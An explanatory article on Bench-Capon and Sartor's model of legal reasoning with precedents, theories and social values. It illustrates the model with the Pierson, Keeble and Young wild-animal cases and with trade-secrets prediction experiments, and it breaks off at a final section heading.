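# Bench-Capon and Sartor's model of legal reasoning with cases, theories and values

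## What problem was the model meant to solve?

In common law countries such as England and the United States, courts decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, called precedents. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to describe this reasoning precisely enough for a computer program to reproduce parts of it. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor published one such attempt, *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. In their model, each side in a lawsuit builds a theory that explains past decisions by the reasons and social purposes that judges prioritized, then applies that theory to the new dispute.

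Bench-Capon was a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool. He had studied philosophy at Oxford and, according to *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013), had drafted arguments for ministers as a trainee in the British civil service. Sartor was a legal theorist at the University of Bologna. They sketched their approach in *Using values and theories to resolve disagreement in law* (2000), stated it formally in *Theory Based Explanation of Case Law Domains* (2001), and expanded the formal statement into the 2003 article.

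### Why rules and facts do not settle a case

Bench-Capon and Sartor begin with a deliberately naive picture of judging, every part of which they think fails. They take it from a 1949 work by the American judge Jerome Frank. It can be written as the equation R × F = D, meaning that the decision D follows from applying the rules R to the facts F.

Facts need interpretation before any rule can apply to them, and two lawyers will describe the same events differently. Everyday notions of similarity don't help much in matching one case to another either. Bench-Capon (2017) mentions in *HYPO'S legacy* a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile because each was dangerous without looking so.

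The rules are no easier to find, because a precedent rarely has a single agreed rule attached to it, and its accepted meaning can shift as later courts use it, a point Bench-Capon and Sartor take from the legal scholar Edward Levi. Even when lawyers have extracted rules from the precedents, those rules usually conflict in the new case, with some supporting the plaintiff (the party who sues) and others the defendant. Such rules are defeasible, which means that each gives a reason for an outcome, but a stronger opposing reason can override it. A court must still decide the case, so it needs a basis for ranking one rule above another.

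### What HYPO and CATO could and could not do

Two earlier programs had made considerable progress in comparing cases. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed one of them, HYPO, in the 1980s for American trade secrets law, under which a firm can sue someone who has misappropriated its confidential information. HYPO held 33 cases and produced arguments in three steps. First, one side cites a similar precedent won by the same side, plaintiff or defendant. The other side then distinguishes that precedent, by pointing to a difference that makes it a poor guide to the current case, and cites counterexamples. Finally, the first side replies.

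Bench-Capon illustrates the steps with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp*, a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets. HYPO's best precedent for the plaintiff was *Space Aero v Darling*. The defendant could answer that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. It could also cite two other precedents, equally close to the facts, that defendants had won.

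HYPO compared cases along dimensions, which are scales that run from favouring one side to favouring the other. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases, used simpler features called factors. A factor is either present in a case or absent from it, and it always counts as a reason for the same side. For example, it is a factor for the plaintiff if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, and a factor for the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the information during negotiations. CATO used 26 factors to describe 148 cases. Once an analyst has listed the factors in two cases, it is easy to find the differences between them.

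Deciding whether a difference should change the result is much harder. HYPO set out the arguments for both sides and left the user to judge which was more persuasive. CATO could also help a student to "downplay" a difference, for example by showing that another factor in the new case supported the same intermediate conclusion as the missing one, or to "emphasise" a difference that had no such substitute. Aleven, in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning* (2003), presents reasoning about the significance of differences as something earlier models had failed to account for. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge this work in a footnote, but observe that the user must still decide whether the argument is persuasive. That seems fair, because CATO's background knowledge connects a factor to a legal issue, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, but offers no basis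 for ranking strong factors that remain on both sides.

Adding more precedents would not have settled every conflict between factors. In 1998 Henry Prakken and Sartor showed how to rewrite a precedent as three rules. The first makes all the plaintiff's factors in the case a reason to find for the plaintiff, the second does the same for the defendant, and the third records which reason prevailed. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, so each side has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations, which gives more than 67 million possible pairings. Many of these comparisons follow from others, since adding a factor for the winner of a precedent only strengthens the winner's case, but Bench-Capon notes that settling the rest would still take more precedents than are available, and probably more than courts have ever decided.

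### Theories and purposes

Bench-Capon and Sartor turned to L. Thorne McCarty for a better account of what lawyers do with precedents. McCarty was a pioneer of the field who had spent years modelling arguments in corporate tax law. He wrote in 1995 that a lawyer or judge facing a hard case must build "a theory of the disputed rules" from which the desired outcome follows. The lawyer must then persuade the relevant audience to prefer that theory to the opponent's.

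McCarty's main example shows what such a theory looks like. In *Eisner v. Macomber* the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether a dividend paid in a company's own shares was taxable income. Earlier decisions had made dividends in cash, or in another company's shares, taxable, and everyone agreed that a mere rise in the value of shares was not. As Ashley explains in *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, a collection of commentaries by Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, Justice Pitney compared the share dividend to a rise in value because Mrs Macomber, the shareholder, owned the same fraction of the company before the dividend (2,200 of 500,000 shares) and after it (3,300 of 750,000). Justice Brandeis, dissenting, argued that cash, bonds, preferred shares and common shares lie on one continuum of risk and return, so it would be irrational to tax one end and exempt the other.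 Both theories fit all the agreed examples but give opposite answers. Ashley uses the case to ask law students on what basis to choose between the two sides if each can find a property that links its case to favourable precedents.

Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, had proposed an answer at the field's 1993 conference in Amsterdam. They argued that law exists to serve social purposes, and that a model that leaves those purposes out cannot explain why one reason prevails over another. Few researchers followed this up at the time. By 1999 Bench-Capon was working on the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument persuades by appealing to values its audience holds. He recalls in the same collection that he then reread Berman and Hafner's paper and found the answer he had been looking for. In their 2000 paper, Bench-Capon and Sartor treat the two ideas as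 effectively the same, since the purpose of a law is typically to advance some value and the audience is the community that lives under it.

The 2000 paper also gives a reason for working with whole theories. Earlier programs tested whether one bundle of factors was closer to the new case than another, or whether one rule outranked another. But a court's decision has to cohere with past decisions and with the future ones it will influence, and comparing isolated pieces loses most of that context.

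### Three cases about wild animals

Berman and Hafner made their argument with three cases that American law teachers often use. In each, someone was pursuing wild animals, another person interfered, and the pursuer sued.

In *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805), the plaintiff was hunting a fox with horse and hounds on open land when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The defendant won because the plaintiff had never gained possession of the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707), the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond with decoys, then shooting and selling them. The defendant, acting out of malice on his own land, frightened the ducks away with guns. The plaintiff won, although he did not possess the ducks either. In *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844), both parties were commercial fishermen. The plaintiff had spread a net about half a mile long and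 drawn it in until only a few dozen feet remained open. The defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish, and the court ruled for him.

Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* goes through the argument that a program like HYPO would support if *Young* were still undecided. The defendant cites *Pierson*, where the pursuer also lacked possession. The plaintiff replies that he was earning a living, unlike the fox hunter, and cites *Keeble*. The defendant answers that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the pond, whereas nobody in *Young* owned the sea, and that his own motive was business competition, not malice. This makes the issues clear, but the method can add nothing further.

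Bench-Capon next considers the judges' reasons. The court in *Pierson* wanted certainty and public peace, and feared that a right based on merely seeing or chasing an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels and actions". In *Keeble* the court thought the decoy trade deserved encouragement because it supplied the nation's markets, and that this benefit justified some loss of certainty. In *Young* the same fish would reach the market whichever man sold them, so the economic benefit does not favour the plaintiff, and the wish for certainty decides the case as it did in *Pierson*. Bench-Capon adds that the decision may also have encouraged vigorous competition. He calls the choice of precedent rational only in the sense that a court can give reasons for it, and does not suggest that those reasons force the result.

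In their 2003 article, Bench-Capon and Sartor reduced the three cases to four factors and three values. A value here is a social purpose that a court promotes when it decides for the side that a factor favours.

| Factor | Present in | Side favoured | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff did not have possession of the animal | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* | Defendant | Less litigation |
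| The plaintiff was pursuing his livelihood | *Keeble*, *Young* | Plaintiff | More productivity |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | *Keeble* | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property rights |
| The defendant was pursuing his livelihood | *Young* | Defendant | More productivity |

The link between possession and litigation is the least obvious entry. Physical possession is a clear test, and clear tests discourage speculative claims. The two livelihood factors promote the same value for opposite sides, so the economic argument loses its force in *Young*.

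Someone has to draw up the table before the model can be applied, and other analysts have drawn it up differently. In *The Missing Link Revisited* Bench-Capon used five factors, counting the openness of the land as a separate reason for the defendant. He also wondered whether *Pierson* needed a factor for the plaintiff. One judge dissented in that case because he thought killing foxes was useful enough for the law to protect. With only the factors above, the plaintiff has no reason on his side, which makes the dissent hard to understand. Even the plaintiff's ownership of the land is doubtful as a factor, since Berman and Hafner thought it played no significant role in the three cases. Bench-Capon accepts that the choice of factors strongly affects the outcome a model predicts.

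### Three levels of disagreement

With factors, precedents and values in hand, Bench-Capon and Sartor can say where two lawyers might part company over a case like *Young*.

Opposing lawyers may disagree about factors, the features of a case that support the plaintiff or the defendant. Each lawyer describes the case by the factors that support their own side, and they can dispute whether a description is apt, such as whether a man whose net had almost closed around the fish really lacked possession of them. Even if they settle this, they still have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them.

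The argument then moves up to precedents, which record how courts weighed competing factors. If an earlier case had the same factors, the lawyers can follow it. Usually no case matches exactly, so the lawyers argue about whether the differences matter. Bench-Capon and Sartor place HYPO and its successors at this level.

To justify an answer about the differences, the lawyers have to move up again, from factors to values, and ask why a factor favours one side. The plaintiff's livelihood counts because protecting it encourages productive work, and lack of possession counts because a clear test prevents lawsuits. Sometimes this settles the dispute, because one side's values include all of the other's or because the opponent concedes that those values take priority. Precedents can also help to rank the values. If *Keeble* shows that a court put livelihood above lack of possession, it also gives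 some evidence that encouraging productivity outranks reducing litigation, and a lawyer can apply that ranking to combinations of factors that no court has yet considered. The model's theories exist to make this step explicit.

Lawyers can appeal to nothing higher than values. They can still disagree about which values the community ought to hold, but Bench-Capon and Sartor treat that disagreement as a matter of politics and general morality rather than positive law (the law as it stands). A community is supposed to share an order of priority among its values, and part of a judge's job is to state it. Communities do change their priorities. Anyone who rejects the current ones is trying to bring about such a change, which is outside the scope of argument from precedent.

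The boundary is less sharp in practice than this suggests. The dissenting judgment in *Pierson* differed from the majority's over how much killing foxes was worth to society. The judge may have been reporting the community's priorities as he understood them or trying to change them, and the account provides no test for telling which. The example also fits poorly with the idea of a single community, since its three decisions come from two countries and span 137 years.

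## How does a theory explain past decisions and decide a new case?

In Bench-Capon and Sartor's model, each side builds its theory from the same background, which consists of the cases, factors and values that an analyst prepares in advance. For the animal cases, the background contains the four factors and three values already listed, along with each precedent's outcome. It lists *Young* twice, once with each outcome, because the case is undecided in the worked example and each party needs a version to argue for.

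### What a theory contains

Bench-Capon and Sartor define a theory as five sets:

1. the cases that the party wants to explain, including the current one
2. the factors that the party considers relevant
3. rules
4. rule preferences
5. value preferences

A rule has the form ⟨F, o⟩, where F is a set of factors and o is an outcome that every factor in F favours. For example, ⟨{plaintiff's livelihood, plaintiff's land}, plaintiff⟩ means that these two factors together are a defeasible reason to find for the plaintiff.

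Following a rule r promotes all the values attached to its factors, a set written rval(r). For the rule just given, rval(r) = {productivity, property}.

Two rules attack each other if they have opposite outcomes. A rule r₁ defeats a rule r₂ if it attacks r₂ and the theory does not rank r₂ above r₁. So two opposed rules defeat each other when the theory ranks neither above the other.

In *Case-based reasoning in the law*, Roth (2003) points out that rules can attack each other only in this way. The model cannot express that one factor cancels the force of another. If a court thought that a poacher's livelihood should not count in his favour at all, an analyst could enter poaching only as a separate reason for the defendant, to be weighed against the livelihood.

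An axiom connects rules to values:

r₁ prevails over r₂ if and only if rval(r₁) outranks rval(r₂).

A party who prefers one rule to another is committed to preferring the values the first rule promotes to those the second promotes. Conversely, a party who prefers one set of values to another is committed to preferring any rule that promotes the first set to any rule that promotes the second. Both kinds of preference are transitive, and no rule or set of values can be preferred to itself.

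A theory explains a past case if it contains a rule that fits the case (all the rule's factors are present), gives the case's actual outcome, and is not defeated by any other rule in the theory that also fits. For the current case, the rule must instead give the outcome that the party wants.

### How a party builds a theory

All five sets start empty. A party fills them by using theory constructors, the permitted steps for adding something to a theory.

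| Constructor | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Include a case | A precedent, or the current case with the outcome the party wants |
| Include a factor | A factor, with a rule that has this factor as its only condition |
| Merge factors | A rule that combines the factors of existing rules for the same side |
| Broaden a rule | A version of an existing rule with one or more factors removed |
| Take a preference from a case | A preference for a rule on the winning side of a precedent over a rule on the losing side, with the matching value preference |
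| Derive a rule preference from a value preference | The ranking of two rules that follows from the ranking of their values |
| Add an arbitrary preference | A ranking of rules or values that nothing else in the theory supports |

A party that includes a case need not include all its factors, since lawyers may disagree about which ones are relevant. Broadening a rule is not strictly necessary, because a party can reach the same rule by merging fewer factors. Bench-Capon and Sartor keep it because lawyers often apply a precedent's rule to a new case that lacks one of the original conditions.

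Past decisions are evidence about priorities, so a party can take a preference between rules from a case. Suppose a theory contains two opposed rules that both fit a precedent, and no preference between them. The rules defeat each other, so the theory cannot explain the decision. But if the theory was the basis of the decision, the judge must have preferred the winning side's rule. The party may therefore add that preference to the theory. This is abduction, an inference from a fact to what would explain it. Bench-Capon and Sartor compare it to the way observations support a scientific theory.

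The inference depends on which rules the theory already contains, so one decision can support different preferences in different theories. In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues contrast this with Prakken and Sartor's three-rule method, which keeps all of the winner's factors together and so goes no further than the precedent definitely confirms. In Bench-Capon and Sartor's model, the parties start with single factors, so their rules apply as widely as possible, and they add factors when they need to account for more cases.

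An arbitrary preference does not help explain any precedent and serves only to obtain the desired result in the current case. The model allows such preferences because precedents often leave a question open, and because an arbitrary preference shows exactly what the parties disagree about. The court's decision then settles the question.

Bench-Capon and Sartor also wrote a Prolog program that offers the constructors in a menu and lists the cases a theory explains. The user still has to decide which constructor to apply.

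### The dispute over *Young*

In the worked example, the parties exchange four theories. The table shows each stage, using Bench-Capon and Sartor's labels. The plaintiff argues for T2 and the defendant for the others.

| Theory | Factors included | Value preferences | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | No possession | None | *Pierson*, *Young* |
| T2 | No possession, plaintiff's livelihood | Productivity over less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
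| T3a | No possession, plaintiff's livelihood, plaintiff's land | None | *Pierson* |
| T3b | As T3a | Productivity and property over less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble* |
| T3c | As T3a | As T3b, and less litigation over productivity (arbitrary) | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| T4a | No possession, both parties' livelihoods | Productivity over less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble* |
| T4b | As T4a | As T4a, and productivity with less litigation over productivity alone (arbitrary) | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |

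The defendant begins by citing *Pierson*. His theory, T1, includes that case, his own version of *Young* and a single factor, the plaintiff's lack of possession. The factor comes with a rule in the defendant's favour. This rule fits both cases and nothing in T1 attacks it, so the defendant needs no preferences.

The plaintiff in *Young* answers by adding *Keeble* and the factor that the plaintiff was pursuing his livelihood. He keeps *Pierson* and the rule about possession, but replaces the defendant's version of *Young* with his own. Two opposed rules now apply to *Keeble*. Since the plaintiff won that case, the plaintiff in *Young* can infer that the livelihood rule prevails over the possession rule, and hence that the value of productivity outranks that of less litigation. The resulting theory, T2, still explains *Pierson*, because the plaintiff there was hunting for sport and the livelihood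 rule does not apply. The new preference explains *Keeble* and decides *Young* for the plaintiff.

In HYPO's terms, the plaintiff has produced a "trumping" counterexample, a precedent for the other side that is closer to the current case than the one first cited. *Pierson* shares only the lack of possession with *Young*, while *Keeble* also shares the plaintiff's livelihood. Bench-Capon and Sartor attribute the strength of this move to the resulting theory, which explains both the defendant's precedent and the plaintiff's. A counterexample that is just as close as the cited case achieves less, because it only shows that the opponent's theory fails to explain a decision.

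The defendant can now distinguish *Keeble* by pointing out that the plaintiff in that case was on his own land. Adding this factor is not enough by itself, because at stage T3a the theory has no preferences. The possession rule and the plaintiff's two rules therefore defeat each other in *Keeble*, as do the possession and livelihood rules in *Young*. The defendant then merges livelihood and land into one rule and uses *Keeble* to support a different preference, that livelihood and land together prevail over lack of possession. The resulting theory, T3b, explains *Keeble* without committing the defendant to the same result in *Young*, where the plaintiff did not own the sea.

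This damages the plaintiff's theory, because his preference for livelihood alone is no longer needed to explain *Keeble* and so begins to look arbitrary. The defendant has blocked the plaintiff's argument but has not yet won, because the livelihood rule and the possession rule still defeat each other in *Young*. To break the tie, the defendant has to assert that less litigation outranks productivity, which neither precedent supports. T3c explains all three cases, but it relies on an arbitrary preference on the point in dispute.

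The defendant does better to accept what the plaintiff said about *Keeble* and distinguish it in another way. HYPO also allows a party to point to a favourable factor in the current case that the precedent lacks, which here is the defendant's own livelihood. At stage T4a the two livelihood rules attack each other and neither prevails, so the plaintiff cannot win. The defendant then merges his livelihood with the plaintiff's lack of possession. The merged rule promotes both productivity and less litigation, while the plaintiff's rule promotes only productivity. If the larger set of values outranks the smaller one, the merged rule prevails and T4b explains all three cases. Bench-Capon and Sartor think that, on Berman and Hafner's reading, the judges in *Young* used this theory.

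No precedent supports the last preference either, so it counts as arbitrary under the definitions. (The published constructor for arbitrary value preferences compares only the values of two single factors. A party who follows it exactly as written has to enter this preference as a ranking of rules, which also adds the ranking of values.) This preference is much easier to accept than the one in T3c, because if both values are good, a decision that promotes both should normally be better than one that promotes only one of them. In 2000 Bench-Capon and Sartor had a constructor for this step, so their final theory for the defendant contained nothing arbitrary, and they concluded that the plaintiff could not produce a better one. By 2001 they had removed the constructor from the standard set, because values can interfere with each other so that promoting two together is worse than promoting one.

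### What the values add

Much of this argument would work with rule preferences alone. Roth gives a simple example that needs the values as well. In a decided case, the plaintiff was pursuing his own livelihood and won, although he did not possess the animal. In the new case, the plaintiff is supporting his family instead. Because the factors differ, a direct comparison does not settle the new case, and in Roth's own theory the two cases would be incomparable. But if both kinds of livelihood promote productivity, the earlier decision implies that productivity ranks above the value of less litigation, and by the axiom the new plaintiff's rule prevails too.

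Bench-Capon and colleagues describe this as going beyond a fortiori reasoning, in which a precedent governs only new cases at least as strong for its winner. In *Truth and Consequence* (2001), Bench-Capon similarly argued that attention to social purposes gives precedents more predictive power. The animal cases do not really demonstrate this benefit, because the only two factors that share a value, the parties' livelihoods, favour opposite sides.

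Roth also points out that the method assumes a conflict between two values always comes out the same way, whatever the context. The axiom makes this a strong assumption. Suppose an analyst added a new factor for plaintiffs, that the plaintiff had tagged the animal, and linked it to less litigation because a tag is easy to verify. On the reading of *Keeble* in T2, productivity outranks less litigation. A defendant who was earning his living could then cite *Keeble*, a case that a plaintiff won, to justify taking a tagged animal. A court might well reply that *Keeble* did not decide this. The new plaintiff could challenge the reading by adding that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the land, as in T3, but as long as the value preference stands, the model cannot limit it to the circumstances in which it arose.

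### Opposed factors with the same value

When two opposed factors promote the same value, the axiom cannot rank them. The plaintiff's livelihood and the defendant's both promote productivity, so for the plaintiff's to prevail, productivity would have to outrank itself, which the definitions forbid. In their later restatement, Bench-Capon and colleagues explicitly allow a party to infer a preference from a precedent only if the two values are distinct.

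In *Young* this helps the defendant. Once a theory includes both livelihoods, the plaintiff cannot win by adding preferences, even arbitrary ones, because his livelihood is the only factor in his favour and it cannot be ranked above the defendant's. He can only leave the defendant's livelihood out of his theory and claim that it is irrelevant.

The model does less well if the facts change slightly. Suppose the plaintiff had closed his net and taken possession of the fish, and the defendant, also a commercial fisherman, had then removed them. Lack of possession no longer applies, so the only factors left are the two livelihoods. A theory that includes both cannot explain a decision for either side, although the plaintiff's claim looks much stronger than it did in the real case. If a court did find for him, an analyst could derive no usable preference from the decision. The analyst could fix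 this by adding possession to the background as a factor for the plaintiff, linked to property. The parties could not add it themselves, because they can use only the factors already in the background.

### The judge's stated reasons

The definition of explaining a case refers only to factors and outcomes, not to what the judge wrote. One can object that a theory may therefore fit every decision and still misrepresent the courts' reasons.

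The defendant in *Young* could build a theory that is not among Bench-Capon and Sartor's four. It includes just two factors, the plaintiff's lack of possession and the plaintiff's ownership of the land. From *Keeble* the defendant infers that owning the land prevails over lack of possession, and so that property outranks less litigation. This theory explains *Pierson* and *Keeble* and gives *Young* to the defendant, without any arbitrary preference. But it attributes *Keeble* entirely to the ownership of the pond, while the court in that case emphasized the usefulness of the decoy trade. Within the model, the plaintiff cannot object that the judge gave a different reason. He could respond by adding his livelihood as a factor, but that would leave *Young* unexplained again.

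Bench-Capon and Sartor contrast two views of precedent in legal theory. On the formalist view, a precedent binds through the rule that the judge stated or plausibly intended. On the anti-formalist view, the record of a case is essentially its facts and its outcome, and later interpreters must explain it in the light of the case law as a whole. The model mainly follows the anti-formalist view, which suits a system in which later courts often reinterpret earlier decisions. Bench-Capon and Sartor still consider judicial opinions relevant, and they propose adding to the background the rules and arguments that judges asserted, so that a theory would gain credit for incorporating them. They leave open how to do this and how to balance that credit against a theory's other merits.

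Such an addition would probably be more useful for checking rules than for checking values. The AI and law researcher Karl Branting observed in 2003 that reported decisions rarely discuss social purposes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Theory and Practice in AI and Law*, reply that this is to be expected, because once courts have settled how competing purposes rank, a judge can cite the precedent instead of repeating the argument. Purposes come up again mainly when someone wants to extend or change the law, as the dissenting judge did in *Pierson*. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that opinions in routine cases contain little evidence for or against the value preferences that a theory attributes to the court.

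## Which theory should win, and how well did such theories fit real cases?

Opposing lawyers can each build a theory that explains the precedents and decides the current case their own way, so a court needs grounds for choosing between theories. Bench-Capon and Sartor think that people judge theories intuitively by their coherence. They do not define coherence, but they list five things that count in a theory's favour:

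1. **Explanatory power.** The theory explains many precedents. Recent decisions and those of higher courts may count for more.
2. **Consistency.** The theory never ranks one rule or set of values both above and below another, either openly or by implication.
3. **Simplicity.** The theory uses few factors.
4. **Safety.** The theory takes account of the factors in the precedents it relies on, so an opponent cannot upset it by adding one.
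5. **Few arbitrary preferences.**

Simplicity and safety conflict. The defendant's last theory in the dispute over *Young*, T4b, omits the fact that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the pond. Bench-Capon and Sartor add this factor to form T5, which explains the same three cases. They then imagine a new case with the facts of *Keeble*, except that the plaintiff is hunting on common land. Under T4b, the plaintiff wins, because livelihood ranks above lack of possession. T5 explains *Keeble* by livelihood and land ownership together, so it supports neither side in the new case until someone adds an arbitrary preference. If the court found for the defendant, land ownership would help explain the decision, which T4b cannot do. If the court found for the plaintiff, there would be no reason to think that land ownership mattered.

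T4b is simpler, but an opponent can always bring in the factor it omits and reinterpret *Keeble*. Bench-Capon and Sartor would include a factor if judges have relied on it in past decisions, and otherwise prefer the simpler theory. To check whether judges relied on it, a lawyer has to read the full text of the decisions, which the background does not contain. Bench-Capon and Sartor give no measure that combines the five criteria.

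Two theories can also tie on all the criteria while supporting opposite outcomes. The plaintiff's T2 and the defendant's theory based only on possession and land both explain the two precedents. Each is consistent, has two factors and no arbitrary preference, and leaves out one of the three factors in *Keeble*.

In 2001 Bench-Capon and Sartor tried to calculate how coherent a theory is, using a method that the philosopher Paul Thagard had developed for comparing scientific theories. They represented cases, rules and preferences as nodes in a network, with links for support and conflict. Each node starts with a value between −1 and 1. Supporting links raise the values of neighbouring nodes, conflicting links lower them, and isolated nodes gradually lose value. The calculation repeats until the values settle, and their average indicates the theory's coherence.

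Bench-Capon and Sartor had to change Thagard's method to handle preferences. A preference only stops the losing rule from counting against the decision in a particular case; it does not make the rule false. They therefore let a preference weaken the link between the losing rule and the case without changing the rule itself. The results largely agreed with their intuitions about the animal theories. They said that showing whether the scores also reflect how lawyers judge theories would take an empirical study.

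### Comparing sets of values

A theory also needs a way to rank combinations of values that no precedent has compared. Promoting more values may not always be better, and several minor values may not together outweigh a major one. Bench-Capon and Sartor avoid the problem by listing each preference individually, and discuss two more general proposals.

Henry Prakken's rule starts from a ranking of single values. A set V₁ is better than a set V₂ if, for every value that only V₂ contains, there is a better value that only V₁ contains. In effect, shared values cancel out, and the set with the most important remaining value is better. This supports the last step in T4b, since productivity and less litigation together are better than productivity alone.

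Bench-Capon and Sartor test Prakken's rule on a poacher who has caught a saleable animal on someone else's land. Deciding for the poacher promotes productivity and less litigation, while deciding against him promotes property. If property ranks highest, the poacher loses under the rule, which seems right. The example also shows that the larger set of values should not always win. But Bench-Capon and Sartor doubt that the highest value should always prevail, however many lesser values oppose it.

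Prakken's rule also affects the treatment of *Keeble*. In T3b, the defendant claims that productivity and property together outrank less litigation. Under the rule, this can be true only if one of the two outranks less litigation by itself. A court that thought the two values were enough together, but not separately, could not express that view.

The legal theorist Jaap Hage proposed more cautious rules. They do not require an initial ranking of values, and they allow a decision to promote a value more or less strongly. They rank one set of values above another only where people could be expected to agree. Bench-Capon and Sartor called Hage's approach "safe" and Prakken's "bold", because Prakken's can settle every comparison but sometimes conflicts with intuition. A court using Hage's rules would need another way to decide the hardest cases, where the rules give no ranking. Bench-Capon and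 Sartor recommended studying how courts use values in practice before choosing between the two approaches.

### Tests on trade secrets cases

The animal cases are too few to test any of this. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) used American trade secrets law instead. They used CATE (Case Theory Editor), a program in which a user builds a theory with the constructors. CATE rejects inconsistent preferences and translates the finished theory into a program that decides cases.

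They took the 26 factors from CATO. CATO had no values, so they grouped the factors under five values of their own.

| Value | Number of factors | Example of a factor | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | 5 | The defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff |
| Reasonable efforts | 6 | The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant |
| Legitimate means | 8 | The defendant developed the information independently | Defendant |
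| Questionable means | 5 | The defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff |
| Material worth | 2 | The products are identical | Plaintiff |

Chorley and Bench-Capon acknowledge that they are not legal experts and that others might group the factors differently. They defend their grouping by pointing out that the five values match the five issues in IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), a program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley that predicts the outcomes of trade secrets cases. Brüninghaus and Ashley derived those issues from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

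The experiments used 32 cases, 14 for building and refining theories and 18 for testing them. Chorley and Bench-Capon built a theory in each of three ways:

- The **safe** theory draws only the conclusions that the precedents strictly justify. For each of four cases, it ranks all the winner's factors together above all the loser's.
- The **simple** theory uses the fewest factors that will cover the 14 cases. Five were enough, and only two cases contained a conflict that needed a preference.
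- The **value-driven** theory starts from a ranking that the authors thought plausible, with confidentiality agreements first, then legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, and the other two values last. They then looked for precedents to support it.

They ran each theory with the factors used to build it, and again with all 26. In the second run, they ranked the factors not used to build the theory by the values those factors promote. This tests a central claim of the model, that what courts reveal about some factors can be applied to others.

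After refinement, every theory misclassified at most one of the 14 cases. The table shows a selection of errors on the 18 test cases and counts a failure to decide as an error. Under "strongest factor", the highest-ranked factor in a case decides it.

| Theory | Strongest factor, original factors | Strongest factor, all 26 | Prakken's rule, original factors | Prakken's rule, all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
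| Safe | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Simple | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Value-driven | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

These results are weak. Plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so a program that always chose the plaintiff would have made four errors, and only two of the twelve combinations in the table made fewer. One of those two, the safe theory with its original factors, made 11 errors before the authors reordered its factors by hand. The claim about values has some support, since the value-driven theory made two fewer errors under either method once it included all the factors. The simple theory got worse, which the authors attribute to overfitting (matching the first 14 cases too closely).

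### Adding up weights

In the next experiments, every factor in a case could contribute to the result. Chorley and Bench-Capon gave each value a weight that reflected its rank. In the value-driven theory, the weights were 0.1 each for questionable means and material worth, 0.3 for reasonable efforts, 0.7 for legitimate means and 1.5 for confidentiality agreements. The program adds the weights on the plaintiff's side and subtracts those on the defendant's. The plaintiff wins if the total is positive.

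In *Emery*, for example, the products were identical (0.1) and the defendant knew that the information was confidential (1.5), but the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders (0.3). The total is 0.1 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the theory correctly predicts that the plaintiff wins.

The table shows the errors on all 32 cases when each value counts once.

| Theory | Original factors | All 26 factors |
|---|---|---|
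| Safe | 5 | 1 |
| Simple | 1 | 5 |
| Value-driven | 2 | 2 |

The best versions made one error, while a program that always chose the plaintiff would have made 11, so they fit these cases well. But the sample is small, and its 32 cases include the 14 that the authors used to build and refine the theories. They had also left out some cases that Aleven flagged as problematic. The simple theory fits less well than its single error suggests. Three of the test cases, all won by plaintiffs, contain none of its five original factors, so it gives no reason to decide them either way, yet at most one of them can have counted as an error.

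If each value counts once, the weights also have no more effect than a ranking would, because each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined (1.5, for instance, exceeds 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2). The highest value that the two sides don't share therefore always determines the outcome, exactly as under Prakken's rule. Lower values can together outweigh a higher one only if the program counts every factor separately, which Chorley and Bench-Capon also tried.

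The two ways of counting give different results in *CMI*. The plaintiff had a non-disclosure agreement and had taken security measures. But competitors already knew the information, the defendant had developed it independently, others could have worked it out from the product, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders and in a public forum. Counting each value once gives 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, which favors the plaintiff. Counting each factor gives 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9, which favors the defendant, who did win. In *MBL*, which the defendant also won, switching from counting values to counting factors makes a correct result wrong. On the published case descriptions, the value-driven theory with all 26 factors makes three errors by either method, one more than the article reports. Chorley and Bench-Capon likewise found no overall difference between the two methods.

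Most versions failed on *Mineral Deposits*, which the plaintiff won. The only factor in his favour was that the products were identical. Against him, he had disclosed information in negotiations, and the defendant could and did work out the secret by taking the product apart. The value-driven weights give 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.9. Chorley and Bench-Capon explain that the court stressed that the plaintiff had lent the product in confidence, which none of the recorded factors captured. If the analyst records this as a confidentiality factor, the total rises by 1.5 to 0.6 and the plaintiff wins. No choice of preferences could have fairly produced this result, because the decisive fact was missing from the background. However, such a repair is rather easy to make once the outcome is known, and an analyst who adds a factor whenever a theory fails can make almost any theory fit.

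### Automating the search for theories

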